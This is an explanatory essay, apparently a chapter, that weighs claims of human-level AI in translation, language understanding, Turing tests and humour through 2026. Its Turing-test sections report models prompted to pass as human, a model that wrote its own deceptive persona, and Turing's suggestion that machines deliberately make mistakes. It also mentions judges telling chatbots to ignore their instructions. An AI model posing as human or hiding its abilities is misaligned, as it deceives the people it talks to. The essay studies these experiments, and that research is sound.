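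This was good evidence about the models of 2021 but is poor evidence about those of 2026. Kocijan and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the study did not cover the newer successes of models without such special training. More recently, *WinoWhat* reworded the WinoGrande test items, and all the models it tested did worse on the new wording. But these were open models from 2024 or earlier, so the result does not show whether the leading systems of 2026 have the same weakness.

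### Leaked items and tired crowdworkers

Levesque and colleagues noted that the schemas would be Google-proof only if nobody posted the answers on the web. Elazar and colleagues report that GPT-3's training text included some of the schemas. OpenAI's check found 132 of them, though GPT-3 did only slightly worse when the company left out the suspect items. Companies now train their models on much of the web, so a high score on an old public test is weak evidence of understanding, even where nobody can show that the model memorised the answers.

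The human scores also have problems. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that people and machines had mostly answered different sets of questions. On SuperGLUE's yes-or-no reading task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while machines answered the whole test. Crowdworkers on another task earned $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to read carefully.

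Some answer keys were wrong too. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer key has yes. A machine that has learned the key's quirks may therefore outscore a careful reader on this question.

By 2023 the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. Yet ChatGPT, which could converse far better than the top-ranked specialised systems, did worse than people on several SuperGLUE tasks. When it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 64.6%, against 80.0% for people and 77.7% for the best specialised system. The rankings were therefore a poor guide to which machine would handle ordinary language better.

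### Which tests still separate people from machines?

In the comparisons that Declerck and colleagues collected in 2023, people still led on a few tests. They were ahead by 8 points on XTREME, which covers dozens of languages, and scored 87% on mathematical word problems, where the best system scored 54.2%. The gap on word problems has surely closed, given what models have since done at the Mathematical Olympiad. People also had a small lead on word meanings, but this is weak evidence of a lasting difference, because the systems tested were older and people scored only 80%.

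A better candidate is SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions about everyday situations. Nine people averaged about 84% on it, and the best model at the end of 2025 scored about 76%. Models have improved a lot in the year since, so even this gap may have closed. Short questions in English no longer reliably distinguish the best models from ordinary readers, and researchers increasingly test models on whole books and long conversations instead.

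## Do machines translate as well as people, and in which languages?

Any text has many good translations rather than one correct answer, so the most trustworthy way to score a translation is to ask people who know both languages. Much of the argument about machine translation is over which people to ask and how much of the text to show them. In November 2014, Hinton expected encoder-decoders to take over machine translation in the next few years. That forecast was easier to check than a claim about quality, because it required only that the main services adopt them.

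### Google's switch in 2016

Google began to replace its phrase-based system with a neural one in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Microsoft and Facebook had also moved to neural networks by the end of 2017. Hinton's forecast therefore came true on time, whereas the promoters of the 1954 demonstration missed a similar deadline by decades. However, Google's encoder-decoder used attention rather than a single thought vector.

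*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the new system made roughly 60% fewer translation errors on several popular language pairs. The raters did not count errors, though. People fluent in both languages compared translations side by side and scored each from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The new system had therefore closed this share of the gap:

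(4.26 − 3.69) / (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.60

From English to Spanish, it closed nearly nine tenths of the gap to human translation. Hinton said in 2017 that the gap had been halved, which was slightly cautious by this measure. But the test was easy, because it used isolated, mostly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites and compared the machine with average bilingual translators.

Encoder-decoders have since lost their lead in turn. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main yearly contest. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that all but one of the outside teams that year used generative language models, the kind behind chatbots.

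### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave the machine and human translations. This definition is lenient because a noisy test can miss a real difference.

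The test set had 2,001 sentences from news stories. Bilingual crowdworkers read one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the meaning. The system's translations did not score significantly differently from professional ones, and they scored clearly higher than translations by non-professionals.

Microsoft published its translations, and two groups rechecked them within months. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English articles. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it is easier to translate. The human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's on the sentences that Chinese journalists had written. The human advantage was also larger when professional translators judged the translations.

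Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk used only articles from Chinese sources and only professional translators as judges. The judges chose between human and machine translations of either single sentences or whole articles.

| Question and length of text | Chose the machine | No preference | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
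| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Even professional judges found no clear difference in accuracy when they compared single sentences, where the machine's small lead was not statistically significant. When they saw the whole article, they preferred the human version. Microsoft had asked only about accuracy, but the judges also preferred the human translations for fluency, both in single sentences and in whole articles.

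Readers can spot some translation errors only by seeing the surrounding sentences. Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so a system translating "went home after the operation" into English has to choose between "he" and "she". Either looks acceptable in isolation, but "he" is wrong if the previous sentence was about a Mrs Li.

Names cause a similar problem. Suppose an article mentions a new phone service ten times, and the translation system has two equally good English names for it. If the system picks one at random each time, every sentence is fine by itself, but the chance that all ten names match is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 500. When they don't match, a reader of the whole article may think it is about two services.

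The two groups then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's. It recommends using professional judges, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language.

WMT's 2019 evaluation led to further claims of parity, and even of superhuman translation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) retested these claims for three translation directions, with more context and better-qualified judges. Only the claim of parity from English to German held up.

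### WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2025

WMT's later evaluations adopted much of this advice. In some of them, professional translators mark every error in each translation, and the organisers include the human reference (the translation that serves as the standard) as if it were another system's output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports where the reference ranked. It came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when it ranked second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish. English to German had two references that year, which ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

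Some of these references were poor. For Chinese to English in 2023, annotators found errors in 87% of the passages in the human reference, which ranked 12th of 16. But the English-Spanish reference had errors in only 19% of its passages and still ranked eighth, so poor quality cannot be the whole explanation.

The 2025 evaluation was larger and harder. Kocmi and colleagues took recent texts written in the source language and used a program to select the most difficult news stories, social media threads and speech. Judges saw whole documents. For most language pairs, they marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. For the two pairs with negative numbers below, the score is a penalty for errors, so closer to zero is better.

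| Languages | Human reference | Best system | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Paid online bilinguals |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Translators |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 (tie) | Translators |
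| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Paid online bilinguals |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Paid online bilinguals |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists and students |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Paid online bilinguals |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists and students |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Paid online bilinguals |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Translators or linguists |
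| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists and students |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Paid online bilinguals |

The human reference translation won in five of the 15 language pairs, tied in one and lost in nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone equalled or beat it in ten. This is much better evidence than Microsoft's, because the judges had the context and the source texts were not themselves translations.

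The choice of judges may still matter. The human version won or tied in five of the six pairs judged by professional translators or linguists hired for the job, but won in only one of the nine judged by others. The comparison is rough, since the languages and translation agencies also differed. But *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowdworkers tend to favour literal machine translations over human ones that depart from the reference. The professional ratings of 2024 are evidence against this explanation, so the choice of judges probably explains only some of the machines' wins.

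Professional agencies produced the reference translations, but Kocmi and colleagues warn that these were checked less thoroughly than a sworn or published translation would be. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-evaluated 40 documents. The results suggested that the official scores had somewhat underrated the human translation, but Gemini's was still clearly better. The researcher also marked especially idiomatic passages, which ordinary scoring ignores. These made up about 4.2% of the human translation and 3.5% of Gemini's. Another system, GemTrans, had the most, at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical errors.

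### The 2026 evaluation

In 2026 the WMT organisers changed how they obtained reference translations. They encouraged translators to correct a machine's draft instead of starting from scratch, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs (WMT, 2026). Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, who had entered the contest themselves, recalculated the results for 16 pairs from the published ratings (*In the Blind*, 2026). Human translation from scratch came first of 44 entries. Corrected machine drafts came eighth when every passage counted equally, and second when every document did.

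This doesn't mean people regained the lead they lost in 2025. Only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations, and they included Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where people had won the year before. Entries were also judged on different passages, so their overall averages are not strictly comparable.

The best machines probably scored close to human translators. The entry from Kanojia and colleagues, which picked from the output of seven models, scored 78.0 on the same passages where translators working from scratch scored 83.7. On a different set of passages, it trailed six of the strongest systems by a similar margin, 5.9 points on average. The contest stopped accepting translations in early July, so the results don't cover models released that autumn.

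Systems did worse on documents with video or images. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those with a video or a screenshot. Judges could watch the video, while systems could rely on an automatic transcript that contained errors.

### Novels and stories

Fiction received the highest scores of any type of text in the 2025 evaluation, although literature is supposed to be the hardest thing to translate. The best system scored 98.4 from English to Japanese. The English source was amateur fan fiction, and the organisers had selected the news texts for difficulty but not the fiction. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice.

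Experiments with expert readers support that suggestion. In 2022 Katherine Thai and colleagues showed professional translators paragraphs from world literature in two versions, a published translation and one from Google Translate. The translators preferred the published translation 84% of the time.

Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger repeated the comparison in 2024 with newer systems, including language models, and varied how people judged the translations. Students who marked errors rated nearly 60% of the published human translations as no better than the machine's, but judges who picked the best and worst versions preferred the human one 80% to 100% of the time. The models' translations were more literal and less varied than the human ones.

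A published translation is also a higher standard than an agency's reference translation, because a publisher chose the translator and an editor worked on the text. This helps explain why the two sets of results differ. By 2024 machines could translate a simple story with almost no errors, but expert readers still preferred the work of good literary translators. It is unclear how much of that gap the models of 2026 have closed.

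### Languages with little written text

In 2025 many language models were worse at languages with little text to learn from, but the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much less affected than the rest. Anthropic's Claude 4 scored about 5 points above the human reference in Chinese and 40 below it in Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers. Gemini was only 10 points below the reference in Icelandic. It also beat the reference in Bhojpuri, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers but relatively little text online. A smaller Google model scored 56.0 in Bhojpuri.

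Every system failed at translating into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Gemini scored slightly higher than the human reference, 9.8 to 9.6, but this does not show human-level translation, because either the reference was very bad or the judges were unreliable. The four judges agreed with each other very little.

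Newer models look far better, at least according to automatic scores. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares translation to and from English for 31 widely used languages and 64 with fewer resources:

| System | Widely used languages | Lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model | 88.3 | 68.4 |

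On these figures, the leading models hardly lose anything. But the scores come from two AI judges, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also came top of the lower-resource test. The test sentences have also been public since 2022. On a separate test with Tibetan, Uyghur and other languages of China, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 by this method and 71.8 by another automatic method, so at least one method must be misleading.

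Automatic scoring programs can give high scores to translations in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues used standard scoring programs to choose the best of many candidate translations for each of 198 documents. For Kazakh, 51 of the chosen translations were in Russian. In 2025, human judges gave 3.2 out of 100 to the system with the best automatic score for Egyptian Arabic. Systems tended to write standard Arabic instead.

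Human ratings from 2026 give firmer grounds for optimism about some of these languages. After Kanojia and colleagues penalised output in the wrong language, their entry scored 81.0 in Armenian and 78.4 in Kazakh, mostly with translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither language had a human reference translation, so these scores show that the translations were useful but not whether they matched human ones.

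### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have too little text to train a model on. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested another way to teach a model, using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They prompted language models with material from a grammar book of more than 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, so any learning happened as the models processed the prompt.

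Tanzer, who did not know Kalamang, learned it from the same material to provide a human baseline. The scores below, out of 100, measure how many short runs of letters a translation shares with the correct one.

| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Models in 2023 could process only part of the book at once. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole book and reported that it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. This is human level in a narrow sense, because Google compared the model with one person who had studied the book. A native speaker would do far better.

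It is also doubtful that the model learned the grammar. Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. For a language that nobody has described, a few thousand translated sentences may therefore help a model more than a careful description of its grammar.

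## Can people tell a machine from a person in conversation?

In a conversation, a judge can ask the machine anything, change the subject and press it on a suspicious answer, whereas a judge of a translation can only read what the machine wrote. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation in 1950, and no machine passed his test in a controlled three-party experiment until 2025.

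### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with a party game. A man and a woman send typed answers from another room to an interrogator, who must work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. Researchers now usually run a simpler version, the three-party Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and must say which is the person.

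Turing expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Popular accounts often reverse this figure. Agrawal, for example, writes in *Guilty until proven human* that Turing predicted a machine would fool an interrogator 30% of the time by 2000. Turing was forecasting how good machines would be by then, not setting a pass mark. Researchers today mostly set the pass mark at 50%, how often judges would pick the machine as the human if they were guessing.

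Turing also saw that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing wrote later in the paper that a machine would give itself away by being too accurate, so it should make deliberate mistakes.

### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

The early programs that fooled people had few abilities that could have given them away. ELIZA, for example, played a psychotherapist, who can answer a statement with a question. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. After five-minute conversations, 10 of 30 judges took it for a person.

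The announcement treated Turing's 30% as a pass mark. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, so a judge could put evasions, grammatical errors and gaps in knowledge down to the boy's age or his English. Marcus proposed his rival test, based on videos, within days of the announcement. Five months later, Hinton warned on Reddit that people had supplied much of the meaning in ELIZA's conversations themselves, and Goostman's judges probably did the same.

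### The San Diego experiments

Language models made the test worth running again. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi et al., 2026) describes an online game from 2023 in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with an unknown partner and guessed whether it was a person or a machine. They were right 68% of the time, but only 60% when the partner was a machine. This kind of game is fairly easy for a machine, because a trusting player may decide that everyone is human. A three-party test is harder for the machine, because the judge compares it with a real person and has to decide which is which.

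Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (March 2025) that a machine had passed the three-party version of the Turing test. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (May 2026), added a longer test. For the original experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

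Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom a judge had to identify. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes to type messages of at most 300 characters. The machines' replies arrived after a delay based on the length of the messages, so that judges could not identify them by their speed. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

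| Machine | Persona prompt | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four, a statistically significant lead in both groups. Even without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time, so they were right in only 64% of those games. Turing's forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time therefore came true, about 25 years later than he predicted.

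The persona prompt told the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture, used slang, wrote very short replies and knew little about most subjects. Like the plainer prompt, it also told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and it supplied recent news and details of the study. The persona alone therefore doubled GPT-4.5's score.

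Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results show what a well-prepared machine can do. They argue that this doesn't invalidate the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a company could train the same behaviour into a model. Their argument is convincing as a defence of the model's ability to converse, but in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concedes that the models may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

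The human participants, who were students and paid volunteers, had no such coaching, and some of them presumably came across as stiff or bored. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the other party's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing had imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In 19% they asked directly whether the other party was human.

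Judges who asked about the weather or about human experiences, both popular topics, were among the least accurate. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model can easily imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because its training text is full of them.

Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a known trick to make chatbots drop their instructions, such as telling them to ignore everything they had been told. Few judges tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so it isn't clear that the tactics themselves worked.

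Judges explaining their choices most often mentioned writing style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation had gone. They were right most often when they cited how directly the other party handled questions or what it didn't know. One judge correctly chose the human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know". Knowing a lot about chatbots or using them often made no consistent difference to accuracy.

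ELIZA's score was at least as high as GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o could hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject and ELIZA could not. Some judges were probably careless, but others expected an AI to be helpful and polite, so when ELIZA answered evasively, they took it for a rude or sarcastic person.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The five-minute games had a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

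Both language models passed again. GPT-5 scored 17 points below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached with Prolific participants, but they are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra time alone. Llama is a fairer comparison because it had the same prompt and the same kind of judge in both tests. Its score fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. ELIZA's score fell from 27% to 17%. More time may therefore help judges a little, but tripling it did not let them reliably spot a language model.

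### A Finnish test in which the model wrote its own persona

Jones and Bergen tested only English, the language with the most training text. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that a model would fail in Finnish, which has far less training text and an everyday spoken form that differs markedly from the written standard. They registered this prediction before testing ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026.

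They also addressed the objection that researchers had written the winning persona. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write its own instructions, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human's.

Of 36 judges, 17 ended up right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, so the prediction failed. The result is also evidence that by 2026 a model could work out on its own how to seem human, which Bergen had doubted earlier models could do. But with only 33 definite verdicts, judges who can spot the machine 60% of the time would usually produce a result not significantly different from guessing. Counting "no significant difference" as a pass has the same weakness here as it had in Microsoft's claim about translation.

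The Finnish judges had plenty of time, since games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Language misled them most. When they relied on features such as slang, grammar or missing commas, they were wrong more often than right, because they assumed that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. They did better when they looked for known habits and limits of language models, or for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

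### Why people did better in some other tests

Di Maio and colleagues organised group chats in which people identified machines with 72% accuracy. In each chat, four participants, some human and some machine, talked for three minutes and then said who they thought was human. Only 17 people took part.

The 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Di Maio and colleagues also report that people recognised 66% of the humans, but that only half of the participants they labelled human were human. If all these figures count individual guesses, about 28% of the participants being judged were human, so someone who called everybody a machine would also have scored 72%. The judges could still tell humans from machines to some extent, because the same figures imply that they labelled only about a quarter of the machines as human.

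The machines in this test were also much easier to spot than GPT-4.5. They were small models that anyone can download, with at most about 20 billion weights. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's, which averaged five words. They sent about three and a half times as many messages as people did and made about half as many spelling mistakes. Giving them a persona that required short replies would have removed the most obvious of these clues.

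Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. It reports 72,191 trials with 1,916 human judges. Conversation was only one of six tasks, which also included captioning pictures and naming the main colour in an image.

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier manuscript of the study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, judges who read finished conversations recognised humans as human 66% of the time, but machines as machines only 47% of the time. The machines were old systems, such as GPT-3.5 and Facebook's Blenderbot, and most were much weaker than GPT-4.5.

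They escaped detection because the judges could not ask questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party version with GPT-3.5, and the judges identified the machine every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to answer, saying it was an AI program, and its answers showed more knowledge of chemistry and physics than most people have. When the researchers used a version of Llama 3 without its safeguards, the judges made some mistakes, but fewer in longer conversations. So live questioning helps judges identify a model that keeps reverting to its role as an assistant, but it helps much less when the model has a good persona.

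### Spoken conversation

Machines did far worse when judges could hear them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking with nine voice systems from 2025, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 people whether the second speaker in each recording was human. Listeners judged the machines human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and judged real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

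The judges heard only short recordings and could not question anybody, which should have made the test easier for the machines. Li and colleagues had also removed any recording in which the system said what it was. The judges could still identify the machines by their voices. Raters thought the systems remembered what had been said and stayed logical almost as well as people did, but gave them lower marks for rhythm, stress, breathing, hesitation and emotion, and for acting too much like an assistant.

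The researchers used speech software to read out scripts, some of them taken from real conversations. Listeners judged these readings to be human more often than they did most of the voice systems, but less often than they did real people. The sound of the voice was therefore part of the problem even when a person had supplied the words. The systems tested date from before the autumn of 2025, so the results don't show how well the newest voices would do.

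### What does a pass show?

The best argument for taking the test seriously is that judges can make up new questions on the spot and follow up on the answers, so nobody can prepare a model for the exact questions. Benchmark questions, such as a set of Winograd schemas, can leak into the training text. Jones and Bergen also argue that, although superficial mistakes can make a machine fail, superficial tricks alone cannot make it pass, because it must seem more human than the real people at least half the time.

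That argument would be stronger if judges relied less on slang and typing errors, which can fool them and often fooled the Finnish judges. The scores also measure language ability poorly. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a persona, though it understood English equally well without one, and GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA.

Low scores are therefore nearly worthless as evidence of poor understanding, but high scores are more informative. ELIZA was evasive and sometimes seemed rude, which helped it with some judges, but it never came near 50%, and it did worse in longer conversations. To get through 15 minutes of small talk, a machine has to work out what the other person means, give a fitting answer and avoid contradicting itself. The test results are good evidence that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can do this about as well as ordinary people. They are very weak evidence about harder uses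 of language, because few judges asked for any.

The need to hide knowledge makes the test even less suitable as a measure of intelligence. A model that correctly answers a difficult chemistry question is more likely to lose. Choosing when to feign ignorance may require a good idea of what a typical 19-year-old knows, but in these experiments the researchers, or in Finland the model's own prompt, had settled much of this in advance. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. Jones calls it "a game about lying", and a person can understand language well without being good at lying.

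Some researchers would drop imitation as a goal. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that calls for a fundamental rethink of how to measure progress in AI. The article objects that the idea of human-like intelligence still shapes the debate, even though researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago.

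Whether a machine passes also depends on who is judging. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, point out that judges can fail to spot a machine either because its text is indistinguishable from a person's or because they miss the clues in it. To separate these explanations, they showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. People found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4, though they still did better than chance.

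A simple statistical program did much better than people. Using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, it correctly separated GPT-4's answers from people's 98% of the time, and GPT-5's 93% of the time. GPT-5 was also better than people at this. People were therefore overlooking many clues that were still in the answers.

Automatic judges also did better than people on Jones and Bergen's conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of the transcripts to automatic judges. The original human judges had been right on 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, was right on 89%.

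The persona also fooled Claude, whose accuracy fell from 96% against language models without a persona to 59% against those with one. It hardly affected GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording. But while Claude recognised ELIZA every time, GPTZero was right about it only 59% of the time, because it had learned to detect the writing of language models and ELIZA is not one.

These results show that the machines' writing differs from people's. They are weak evidence about whether the machines understand language, since a system could punctuate oddly and still follow a conversation perfectly. Searle's Chinese room argument raised the older dispute over whether any behaviour can prove understanding, and a longer test would not settle it.

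### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a longer version of the Turing test by 2029. Each man staked $10,000, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

The two men agreed on rules that are much stricter than those of any experiment so far. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging typed messages with each of four candidates, one machine and three people. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human, and ranks the four from least to most human. The machine has to meet two conditions:

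- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The machine would have to keep its life story consistent for two hours with each judge, whereas GPT-5 had to do so for 15 minutes. Judges would also have time to get past small talk, return to earlier answers and try the odd questions that worked best in San Diego. A poor voice would not matter because the test uses only text.

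With so few judges, luck matters too. If a machine imitated people so well that the judges could only rank the four candidates at random, it would have a 9 in 16 chance, or about 56%, of meeting the second condition, with ties counting in its favour. It would therefore fail a single contest nearly half the time, though several attempts would improve its chances.

In December 2026 the bet is still open. Jones and Bergen's longest conversations lasted 15 minutes, which is too short to decide it. The Finnish games were longer, but a typical judge asked only about five questions. Hinton in effect sided with Kapor in his 2018 forecast about a two-hour test. The stakes were even in 2002, but Kurzweil now looks more likely to win, because machines already pass the short version of the test and have three more years to improve. His main risk may be that companies train their chatbots to say they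 are machines, so someone would have to build or adapt one to pose as a person for two hours.

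## Do machines get jokes, irony and poetry?

Few judges in the Turing tests asked for anything harder than small talk. Hinton expected irony, jokes and poetry to take machines longest, so we can use them to check the order of his forecasts as well as the dates. "Irony is going to be hard to get," he told The Guardian in 2015. "You have to be master of the literal first." He later told Robinson something similar about poetry, jokes and satire, although in that case he meant understanding them as well as people do.

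Understanding a joke and writing one are different skills in people, and they have turned out to be different in machines too.

### What a listener has to work out

Suppose a man comes in soaked to the skin and says, "Lovely weather." To get the remark, a listener has to:

1. work out the literal meaning, that the weather is good;
2. notice that this conflicts with the wet clothes;
3. decide that the man knows this, and is neither mistaken nor lying;
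4. infer what he wants to convey, which is that the weather is awful and he is fed up with it.

The third step depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) showed people identical remarks attributed either to a person or to an AI companion. People took the remarks as ironic less often when they thought an AI had made them, presumably because they were more likely to see the contradiction as a mistake.

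Puns require a different kind of reasoning. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) gives the example "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon". The reader has to notice that "dragon" is not a verb, find the similar-sounding "drag on", and see that both meanings fit, because long stories drag on and fairy tales have dragons. The joke would be much weaker if the sentence were about long meetings, because "dragon" would still sound like "drag on" but would have nothing to do with the subject.

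Hinton's order makes sense for irony, since a machine that fails at the first step cannot do the later ones. But that dependence is no reason to expect a long delay between the first step and the last.

### PaLM's joke explanations

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that could explain jokes. According to The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022), Google's researchers wrote the test jokes themselves so that PaLM could not have been trained on copies from the web. The prompt included two other jokes, with explanations, as examples.

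In one of the new jokes, Google hires an eloquent whale for its TPU chip team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that a pod is both a group of whales and a group of TPUs. Vice's *Google is teaching AI to explain your jokes to you* describes another, which asks for the difference between a zebra and an umbrella and then states the actual difference. PaLM recognised this as an anti-joke, in which the listener expects a funny answer and gets an obvious one.

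Google published only a handful of these explanations. It did not report how often PaLM failed, compare its explanations with people's, or check whether it would invent explanations for sentences that only looked like jokes. The researchers acknowledged that their jokes used familiar devices such as wordplay. The demonstration was good evidence that a model could explain some new jokes, but it did not show how reliably.

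It strongly impressed Hinton. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says that getting a joke "had always been a criterion for me" of whether these systems really understand. "Always" may be hindsight, because in 2014 he recommended questions about pictures as a test.

He also describes the jokes as only one of two things that made him realise how dangerous AI was. The other was that neural networks can share what they know far faster than people can. The Information Age headline attributes the realisation to the joke alone, but in the article his remark about realising "that we were history" comes after the point about sharing knowledge. PaLM's explanations therefore did more to change his view of what machines understood than to convince him, on their own, that machines would overtake people.

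### The New Yorker caption contest

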